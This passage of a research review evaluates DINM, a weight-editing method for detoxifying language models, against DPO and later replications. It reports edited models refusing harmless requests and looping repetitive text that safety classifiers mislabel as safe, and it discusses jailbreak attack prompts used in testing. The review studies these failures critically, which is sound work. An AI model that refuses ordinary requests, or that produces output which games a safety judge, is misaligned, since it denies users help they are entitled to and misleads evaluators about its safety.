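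DINM's score also includes the effect of the suffix. On new questions with new attack prompts, the suffix alone raised Mistral's score by 26.1 points, while the edit alone raised it by 11.9. If DINM generalized because it erased toxicity, the edit should have done much better, since it is the only part that could erase anything.

The comparison on LLaMA2 is less reliable. One table in the paper gives DINM's average as 92.20, and another, in the appendix, gives 88.23. The two tables also give different scores for the original LLaMA2. The four-point difference in DINM's average is larger than the gap between DPO and DINM on Mistral, so the LLaMA2 figures are too inconsistent to support a close comparison.

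### Where DPO's effect comes from

The 2025 version of Yang and colleagues' study examines the effects of DPO in more detail, using GPT-2 medium, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Like Lee's work, it uses "toxicity" to mean abusive language. In all four models, DPO left the value vectors almost unchanged, with a cosine similarity of 0.99 to the originals. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that DPO barely altered the toxicity score of layer 32.

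The simple bypass account, in which DPO works mainly by turning down toxic neurons, fits the evidence less well. Yang and colleagues selected the 256 neurons in each model whose value vectors were most closely aligned with their toxicity probe, and set those neurons' activations in the original model to their average values after DPO. If the account is right, this change should reproduce most of DPO's effect. On Mistral, it lowered the toxicity score from 0.507 to 0.455, while DPO lowered it to 0.191, so these neurons accounted for 16.5% of the reduction. The share was about 24% on GPT-2 medium, 3.1% on Llama and 2.5% on Gemma.

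The rest came from small shifts in neurons throughout the network. After DPO, roughly half of all MLP neurons contributed less to toxicity and the other half contributed more, with a net reduction. The shifts that reduced toxicity were lower activations for value vectors that point towards it and higher activations for those that point away from it. When the researchers copied only these shifts into the original Mistral, its toxicity score fell to 0.138, lower than the score after DPO.

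They could also imitate DPO without training. Changing the activations of 55% of neurons by 1% each, in whichever direction reduced toxicity, lowered Mistral's toxicity score to 0.125 and Llama's to 0.241, the same as DPO's score on Llama. It also modestly reduced how well the models' continuations of Wikipedia sentences matched the real ones.

These results partly support Wang and colleagues' account. DPO seems to leave the capacity for toxic language in the weights, and Yang and colleagues describe harmful capabilities as "thinly masked". But DPO does not mainly route information around one toxic region, and the toxicity it masks doesn't appear to be confined to one. That raises doubts about DINM, which edits only one of Mistral's 32 value matrices. Compliance with harmful requests might be more concentrated than abusive language is. But if it is spread as widely, even erasing it completely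 from layer 32 would leave 31 value matrices that still contribute to it.

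## Did DINM's results hold up in later tests?

In later tests, DINM again made models give fewer unsafe answers, but it often damaged them badly. Some edited models refused almost everything, and others repeated the same text over and over, which a safety classifier can wrongly label as safe. This matters for the erasure claim because a model that can no longer answer properly will look detoxified whether or not any toxicity has been erased.

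### Early signs in the original paper

Wang and colleagues disclosed both problems. When they asked edited models which city the International Criminal Court is in, the models usually apologized and said they had no opinions or biases. The researchers call this overfitting, because the models were copying the refusal from their training example. They say it explains why DINM lowered Mistral's question-answering accuracy from 51.24 to 47.53.

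They also list repetition among DINM's limitations. In one example, they edited Mistral with the question about selling stolen art and printed its answers to five test prompts. Four of the answers kept repeating the same sentence, such as a statement that manipulating the stock market is illegal and unethical.

The damage depended on the example used for the edit. An appendix gives results for three edits, and the main figures for general abilities match the edit that harmed question answering least on both models. The other two edits cut Mistral's accuracy to 44.56 and 36.56.

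### Refusing harmless requests

In May 2025, Lu and colleagues tested over-refusal directly. They gave harmless requests to a model before and after editing and used a small language model to score how similar the two answers were in meaning. They call this score defense locality (DL), and 100 means that the answers match. They also measured fluency on harmless requests:

fluency = −Σ P(k) log₂ P(k)

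Here P(k) is the number of times a short phrase k occurs divided by the number of phrases in the answer. The score is low when a few phrases make up most of the text.

| Model edited with DINM | Average DG | DL | Fluency, before → after | Question answering, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B-Instruct | 99.40 | 3.92 | 7.89 → 1.20 | 64.83 → 62.98 |
| LLaMA2-7B-Chat | 86.74 | 13.55 | 7.66 → 3.43 | 55.15 → 53.37 |
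| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 73.95 | 66.16 | 7.41 → 6.69 | 59.18 → 59.57 |

LLaMA3's fluency score dropped from 7.89 to 1.20. A text made of N equally common phrases scores log₂ N, so this is like going from about 237 such phrases to slightly more than two. When asked what to feed a sick girlfriend, the edited LLaMA3 generated repeated apologies. The edited LLaMA2's response to a question about the differences between Python and JavaScript called the question unreasonable.

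DINM's average DG was highest on the model whose harmless answers changed the most and lowest on the one whose harmless answers changed the least. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but this is what one would expect if some of DINM's generalization came from the edited models refusing everything. On LLaMA3, a DG of 99.40 is very little evidence that the model can still tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

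Wang and colleagues missed this partly because they measured fluency only on malicious prompts, where a refusal is the right answer. Scores on their other two tests, question answering and summarization, barely changed in the new study either. This is odd, since a model that refuses everything should fail both. These benchmarks use their own prompt formats, which may not trigger the refusals. A trivia answer is also only a few words long, so a model could give it before starting to loop.

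A simpler explanation for the Mistral results may be that the benchmarks weren't measuring the edited models. DINM, FT-L and a third editing method, WISE, all had exactly the same question-answering accuracy, 59.57, and their summarization scores differed by at most 0.01. Three different edits are unlikely to produce such similar scores by chance.

Lu and colleagues were promoting a rival method, ToxEdit, so their comparison deserves some caution. ToxEdit's DL was about 95 or higher on all three models, but they had trained its classifier on 6,000 prompts from SafeEdit, the benchmark they used for testing. When they trained it on 1,000 prompts from other sources, ToxEdit's DL on LLaMA3 was only about 65, roughly the same as FT-L's. They also say they ran each baseline with the settings from its original paper, but the DINM paper has none for LLaMA3, so an unsuitable learning rate might explain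 the worst result. DINM's safety scores on LLaMA2 match the original ones to the second decimal place, so they were probably copied, not independently replicated.

None of this explains DINM's score of 13.55 on LLaMA2, a model for which Wang and colleagues did publish settings. FT-L scored 76.01 on the same model, so editing doesn't have to change harmless answers this much.

The problem doesn't seem to come from DINM's choice of layer, because ToxEdit edits a middle layer and did almost as badly as DINM without its classifier. ToxEdit's DL on LLaMA3 fell from 95.36 to 6.71 when the classifier was removed. Training a value matrix to refuse seems to make a model refuse in general unless something limits the effect to harmful prompts. DINM's KL penalty is supposed to do that, but it uses only one ordinary question. In the original paper, removing the penalty changed question-answering accuracy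 by less than 1.5 points on either model.

### Repetition that looks like safety

A classifier may well label an answer such as "Car. Car. Car. Car" safe because it contains nothing harmful, even though it is useless. Dong and colleagues named this problem pseudo-detoxification in February 2026. They tested DINM on six models with 50 SafeEdit cases and counted repetitive answers as well as unsafe ones. Their detector flags only extreme repetition, such as an answer dominated by one word or one that ends in a loop.

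With a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴ and 10 steps, DINM eliminated nearly all unsafe answers, but most of the models became severely repetitive. Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Ministral-8B (a later Mistral AI model) produced almost nothing but repeated text. The main exception was Alibaba's Qwen2-7B, which gave safe answers without noticeable repetition.

A fair objection to this test is that it used the same learning rate for every model. Wang and colleagues chose that rate for LLaMA2, but it is 50 times the rate they chose for Mistral. An edit that strong could easily break a model that a weaker edit would leave intact.

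Dong and colleagues also tried five learning rates, from 1 × 10⁻⁵ to 1 × 10⁻³, with 1 to 15 steps. Stronger edits generally produced fewer unsafe answers and more repetition. On Mistral, small learning rates reduced unsafe answers gradually, but the improvement leveled off early. The researchers conclude that such rates don't achieve meaningful detoxification.

This conflicts with the original result. The sweep covers the exact setting that Wang and colleagues used for Mistral, 1 × 10⁻⁵ for 10 steps, with which they reported safe answers to 95.41% of the prompts used for the edits. The conflict is unresolved, though some explanations are more likely than others:

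- **The suffix** is an unlikely cause. Wang and colleagues got an even higher score, 99.06, without it.
- **The sample** was much smaller, 50 cases instead of 1,350, but a method with a 95% success rate should leave only two or three unsafe answers out of 50.
- **The model** may differ. Wang and colleagues used the base model Mistral-7B-v0.1, while the later study doesn't specify a version.
- **The classifier** certainly differs. The original study used its own RoBERTa classifier, and the later one used Gemini 2.0 Flash, a general-purpose Google model.

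The strength of the edit may matter less than it first appears. Dong and colleagues looked for the setting that gave the fewest unsafe or repetitive answers on Mistral, and chose a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ for 2 steps. The learning rate times the number of steps, a crude measure of an edit's size, is 1 × 10⁻⁴ for both groups. So they seem to disagree more about how safe Mistral is after the edit than about how strongly to edit it.

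Neither classifier has been tested well on broken text. Wang and colleagues measured their classifier's 97% accuracy on about 300 labeled answers, not on the output of edited models. Dong and colleagues had two people check Gemini's judgments and found at least 95% agreement, but they used answers from Qwen2, which they chose because it repeated itself the least.

### A rerun with two judges

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DSCD*, had already run DINM on Mistral-7B-v0.1, the same version as in the original paper, and scored it with a RoBERTa classifier. (Two of the authors also worked on the 2026 study.) Their results narrow the disagreement:

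| Mistral-7B-v0.1, share of safe answers | Original result | Original result without suffix | 2025 rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt used for the edit | 95.41 | 99.06 | 89.07 |
| Same question, no attack | 99.19 | 82.85 | 91.93 |
| Same question, new attack | 95.00 | 63.76 | 53.30 |
| New question, same attack | 99.56 | 95.40 | 88.89 |
| New question, new attack | 93.59 | 60.60 | 51.00 |

DINM still did well against the attack prompt used in the edit, but its scores against new attack prompts were more than 40 points lower than in the original paper. These lower scores look more like the original results without the suffix. However, an example in the *DSCD* paper includes the suffix, so leaving it out may not explain the drop.

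DINM's measured gain on LLaMA2 depended heavily on the judge. With RoBERTa, DINM raised the average score (which includes DS) from 57.52 to 95.20. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, the average rose from 42.86 to 61.33, about half the gain. On the hardest test, which combined new questions with new attack prompts, GPT-4o rated 42.86% of the edited model's answers safe, compared with 45.71% of the original model's. Judging by the percentages, GPT-4o probably rated no more than about 50 answers per test, so the three-point gap is not meaningful, but there is no sign that DINM helped on this test.

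Qwen2 is again the exception. DINM raised its average score from 36.73 to 74.28, according to GPT-4o. In the 2026 study, with tuned settings, the number of unsafe answers to 100 English prompts fell from 84 to 7, or to 3 by the human judges' count. This is the best evidence that DINM can make a model much safer without breaking its language. But neither study tested whether the edited Qwen2 still answered harmless requests, so over-refusal could account for part of the improvement.

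### Several edits and several languages

Wang and colleagues reset the model after every edit. A developer would want to keep earlier fixes while adding new ones, which Wang and colleagues list as a problem for future work. Dong and colleagues edited each model ten times in a row, using the settings that had worked best for it, and tested it on all ten cases after each edit.

Failures, meaning unsafe or repetitive answers, fell steadily only for Llama2-7B. Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B became severely repetitive. Ministral-8B didn't repeat itself, but its unsafe answers increased, which suggests that the edits were interfering with one another. Even Qwen2 got worse after more than eight edits. The researchers tested only one random order of edits, so another order might have given better results.

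If each edit removed some of the same underlying toxicity, later edits should have had less left to remove. The results fit better with each edit adding its own push towards a refusal. In that case, ten individually harmless pushes could together overwhelm the model's normal predictions. But repeated erasure could also damage a model if toxic and useful content share the same weights, so we can't tell from this experiment which explanation is right.

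The same study translated 100 cases from English into Spanish, French, Chinese, Bengali, Hindi, Thai, Malay and Vietnamese. When the edit and the test used the same language, DINM worked consistently only on Qwen2. It was much weaker on other models, especially in Bengali and Hindi, and it made Ministral less safe in some languages.

Edits made in English mostly failed to protect the other languages. Qwen2 was again the main exception. An English edit cut its unsafe answers in Chinese from 86 to 3 out of 100, while FT-M, a variant of FT-L, left 41. The usual failure to transfer counts against the erasure account. If an edit removed something the model needs to comply with harmful requests, translating the request shouldn't restore the old behavior, unless the model stores that ability separately for each language.

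### Would the edit survive further training?

Nobody seems to have published a test of DINM after further fine-tuning, which is an important gap in the evidence for erasure.

Research suggests that other edits are often fragile. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) found that training on unrelated data removed some factual edits, and that training all the weights removed more than lighter methods did. But some edits that had failed at first began to work after the extra training. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) found that edited facts in GPT-2 XL survived further training less well than facts from the model's original training. *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?* (2025) found that fine-tuning image generators partly reversed edits meant to prevent unsafe images.

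DINM's refusals are also a late addition to a model, so they could fade in the same way. But most of this evidence concerns facts, and a model could lose an edit without regaining its old behavior. It could stop refusing, for example, and still be unable to give a useful harmful answer. A test of DINM would therefore have to check what the model says once it stops refusing.

### How later papers used the claim

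Several papers repeat the contrast between suppression and erasure without testing it. For example, the introduction to *On Localizing and Deleting Toxic Memories in Large Language Models* cites Wang and colleagues for the view that common safety methods often suppress toxic output without addressing its cause in the parameters. The paper's experiments used a different editing method on GPT-2 XL and showed a similar trade-off. The most effective edit cut the share of toxic continuations from 62.86% to 28.61%, but perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text, increased from 78.18 to 106.06.

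Later work has also stated the claim more strongly. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* changes the original paper's "to a certain extent" to "to a greater extent". *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) describes DINM as locating and detoxifying "toxic neurons", but the original paper leaves work on individual neurons for future research.

Other researchers have built on DINM's method. DSCD (Detoxification with Self-Constrained Decoding) uses DINM's distance formula to find a toxic layer, but it suppresses toxicity while the model runs instead of editing the weights. It combines the next-word predictions that some layers would make into a "toxic" prediction, then lowers the probability of the words that are likely under that prediction.

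The DSCD results also give only weak support to DINM's way of finding toxicity. On LLaMA2, using the toxic layer alone raised the average safety score from 57.52 to 61.71. Using the layer whose predictions differed most from the final layer's, chosen without regard to toxicity, raised it to 60.00.

DINM has had a clearer success on a task unrelated to toxicity. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026) used it to make models write code with fewer security flaws. DINM improved security by 11.27% on average, the most of any method compared, followed by UltraEdit at 6.54%. This is good evidence that DINM can teach a model a general habit by editing one layer. It also suggests that DINM doesn't need to find and remove toxicity to be effective.
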